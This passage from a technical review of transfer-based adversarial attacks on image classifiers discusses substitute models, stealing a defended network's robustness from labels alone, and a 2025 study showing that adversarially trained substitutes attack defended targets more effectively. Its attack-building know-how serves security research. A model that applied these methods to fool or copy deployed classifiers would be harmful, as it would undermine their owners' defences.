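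The comparison with the 2016 attack is also uneven because FGSM sends the target one finished image, while the new attack checks its progress against the target at every step, up to 1,800 times per CIFAR-10 image. The new attack is therefore partly a query attack. On Defense-GAN, a substitute trained on noisy digits with their ordinary labels succeeded on all 100 digits, doing better than the one trained on the target's logits. Querying the target during the attack may therefore have mattered more than training the substitute to copy it, at least for that defence.

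Hashemi and colleagues did not attack a distilled network, but their method looks well suited to one because a distilled network's probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1, while its logits still vary from image to image.

### Copying the robustness itself

An adversarially trained target seems easier to copy than an ordinary one. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) queried targets of both kinds with a public set of images and trained copies on the answers. Copies of adversarially trained targets had up to 1.2 times the accuracy of copies of ordinary targets, and agreed with their targets up to 1.2 times as often, with less than three quarters of the queries. The copies of adversarially trained targets also resisted adversarial examples better. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a network's probabilities less extreme, so each answer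 carries more information.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, went further, with an attacker who sees only labels and has no real images. A generator produces synthetic images, guided by the current copy. The attacker then moves each image towards the copy's decision boundaries by repeating the step

x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓ H(x))

where H is the entropy of the copy's probabilities, which is high when the copy is undecided. The target labels the result, and the copy trains on that label. An image on which the copy is undecided is a good question to ask, since the answer shows on which side of the target's boundary it lies.

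Earlier work pushed images towards equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues found that this clusters the images around the few points where all classes meet, whereas maximising entropy spreads them along the boundaries between similar classes.

On CIFAR-10 the copy reached 77.86% clean accuracy and 39.51% under AutoAttack, 4.71 and 8.40 points below the target. The attacker obtained most of the target's robustness without adversarial training on any real photographs. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker needs a robust copy to fool a robust target by transfer. Tests by Mądry and colleagues in 2017 support this. Attacks made on a separately trained copy of their PGD-trained network lowered the network's accuracy far more than attacks made on an undefended substitute. That copy was not trained on the target's outputs, so one that was might produce stronger attacks.

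### Substitutes that have a defence

Robust copies work as substitutes because they are robust, so an attacker can skip the copying and use any defended network. Ross and Doshi-Velez found this in 2017, when examples made on their gradient-regularised networks fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, even a network trained with both a gradient penalty and adversarial training was vulnerable to these examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that the penalty might be useful to attackers as well as defenders.

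This small experiment used one-step attacks and a single small architecture. The distilled networks were mostly poor substitutes because their gradients had vanished.

Later work found that making a substitute slightly robust can help an attack more than making it highly robust. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that training a substitute to resist only very small perturbations makes targeted examples transfer much better, even between convolutional networks and transformers.

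*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains this as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the substitute's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but it also makes the substitute's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets, which hinders transfer. With mild adversarial training, the first effect is larger. The paper found the same trade-off in substitutes trained with gradient penalties. It recommends combining an input-gradient penalty with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

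### The 2025 study of 36 architectures

The largest test of defended substitutes is *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025. It compares 36 ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary version and an adversarially trained one. Its transfer test used four small architectures as substitutes (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets, again in both versions. The attack was momentum integrated gradients, which averages gradients over progressively brighter copies of the image, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images.

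| Substitute | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Defended substitutes did better against both kinds of target, by about 6 points against ordinary targets and 35 against defended ones.

*Defense That Attacks* also concludes that defended models are especially vulnerable to one another, because defended targets attacked from defended substitutes had the lowest accuracy, 13.16%. Much of the difference comes from the defended targets' lower clean accuracy. Attacks from defended substitutes cut accuracy by about 51 points for both defended and undefended targets, though this was a larger share of the defended targets' clean accuracy.

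The advantage of a defended substitute against ordinary targets also depends on the architecture. Adversarial training improved MobileNetV2 as a substitute by 12 points, but EfficientNet-B0 by only 3. The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 left ordinary targets with 22.8% accuracy and was a better substitute than the defended versions of the other three architectures. When the substitute and target came from the same family, the ordinary substitute usually worked better. An ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45% accuracy, compared with 11.95% for the defended DenseNet121. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an undefended substitute.

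Against defended targets, every defended substitute reduced accuracy more than any ordinary substitute did. The most effective ordinary substitute left its target with 38.85% accuracy, while the least effective defended substitute left its target with 27.80%.

The perturbation budgets limit what these results show. The study trained its defended networks at 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255, eight times as much. A direct 20-step PGD attack at 5/255 had already reduced the eight defended targets' accuracy to between 6% and 13%, so they had almost no robustness at 16/255. They kept 48% accuracy against ordinary substitutes because those attacks were poorly aimed, while attacks from defended substitutes were better aimed at weaknesses the targets already had.

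Defended substitutes help less when the attack stays within the perturbation budget that the defence was built for. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, they helped against a robust Swin-L but still did less than half as well as AutoAttack.

### Why the studies disagree about ordinary targets

Mądry and colleagues found that attacks built on a PGD-trained substitute were far less effective against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network than attacks built on an ordinary substitute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that attacks transferred weakly from defended to ordinary models. The 2025 study found the reverse.

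Differences in how robust the substitutes were probably explain much of the gap. Mądry and colleagues trained their substitute at 8/255, while 2/255 is mild training, at half the usual ImageNet budget. Their attack also stayed within the budget that the substitute had trained to resist. An image changed by that little may not fool even the substitute it came from, in which case it is unlikely to fool another model. The 2025 attack went far beyond the training budget, so its examples were strong against the substitute too. Finally, the CIFAR-10 substitute and target had the same architecture, and the 2025 study also found that ordinary substitutes were better in that case.

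### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The three factors that Demontis and colleagues identified explain most of this pattern. The size of the target's input gradient doesn't depend on the substitute, so a defended substitute can help only through the alignment of its gradient with the target's or the variability of its loss.

Attacks made on a defended substitute transfer modestly better to ordinary targets because the substitute's loss is less variable. An ordinary network's loss has many small peaks that other networks don't share, and a many-step attack tends to climb one of them. Adversarial training and gradient penalties flatten these peaks, so an attack on the smoother network has fewer of them to climb.

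Alignment explains why the gain is much larger against defended targets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that defended networks respond mostly to edges, so most of the perturbation from an ordinary substitute falls where a defended target hardly responds. If the cosine between the attack direction and the target's most efficient direction is 0.1 for an ordinary substitute and 0.4 for a defended one (invented figures), the distance formula implies that the defended substitute's attack needs a quarter of the change to cross the same boundary.

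Making a substitute more robust smooths its loss but reduces its alignment with ordinary targets, so the best substitute for an ordinary target is only slightly robust. For a defended target, more robustness improves both smoothness and alignment, at least until the substitute becomes too hard to attack within the budget.

### What publishing a robust model does for attackers

*Defense That Attacks* calls this an ecosystem risk because a developer who publishes an adversarially trained network protects its users but also gives attackers a good substitute for other people's defended models. The paper recommends that evaluations measure how well a model's adversarial examples transfer, as well as how well the model resists attack.

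Published robust models add little danger for owners of undefended models. Attackers already have undefended substitutes that work about as well, and strongly robust networks, such as those at the top of RobustBench, may work worse. The danger is greater for owners of defended models, because attacks from an undefended substitute rarely succeed against them, and a published robust substitute saves the attacker the computation of adversarial training. Withholding the weights helps only partly, since Yuan and colleagues copied most of a network's robustness from labels alone.

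Common benchmarks can miss attackers who adapt to the defence. Wang and colleagues use an undefended substitute by default, so the low success rates they report against their adversarially trained target mostly apply to an attacker who did not adapt to the defence.
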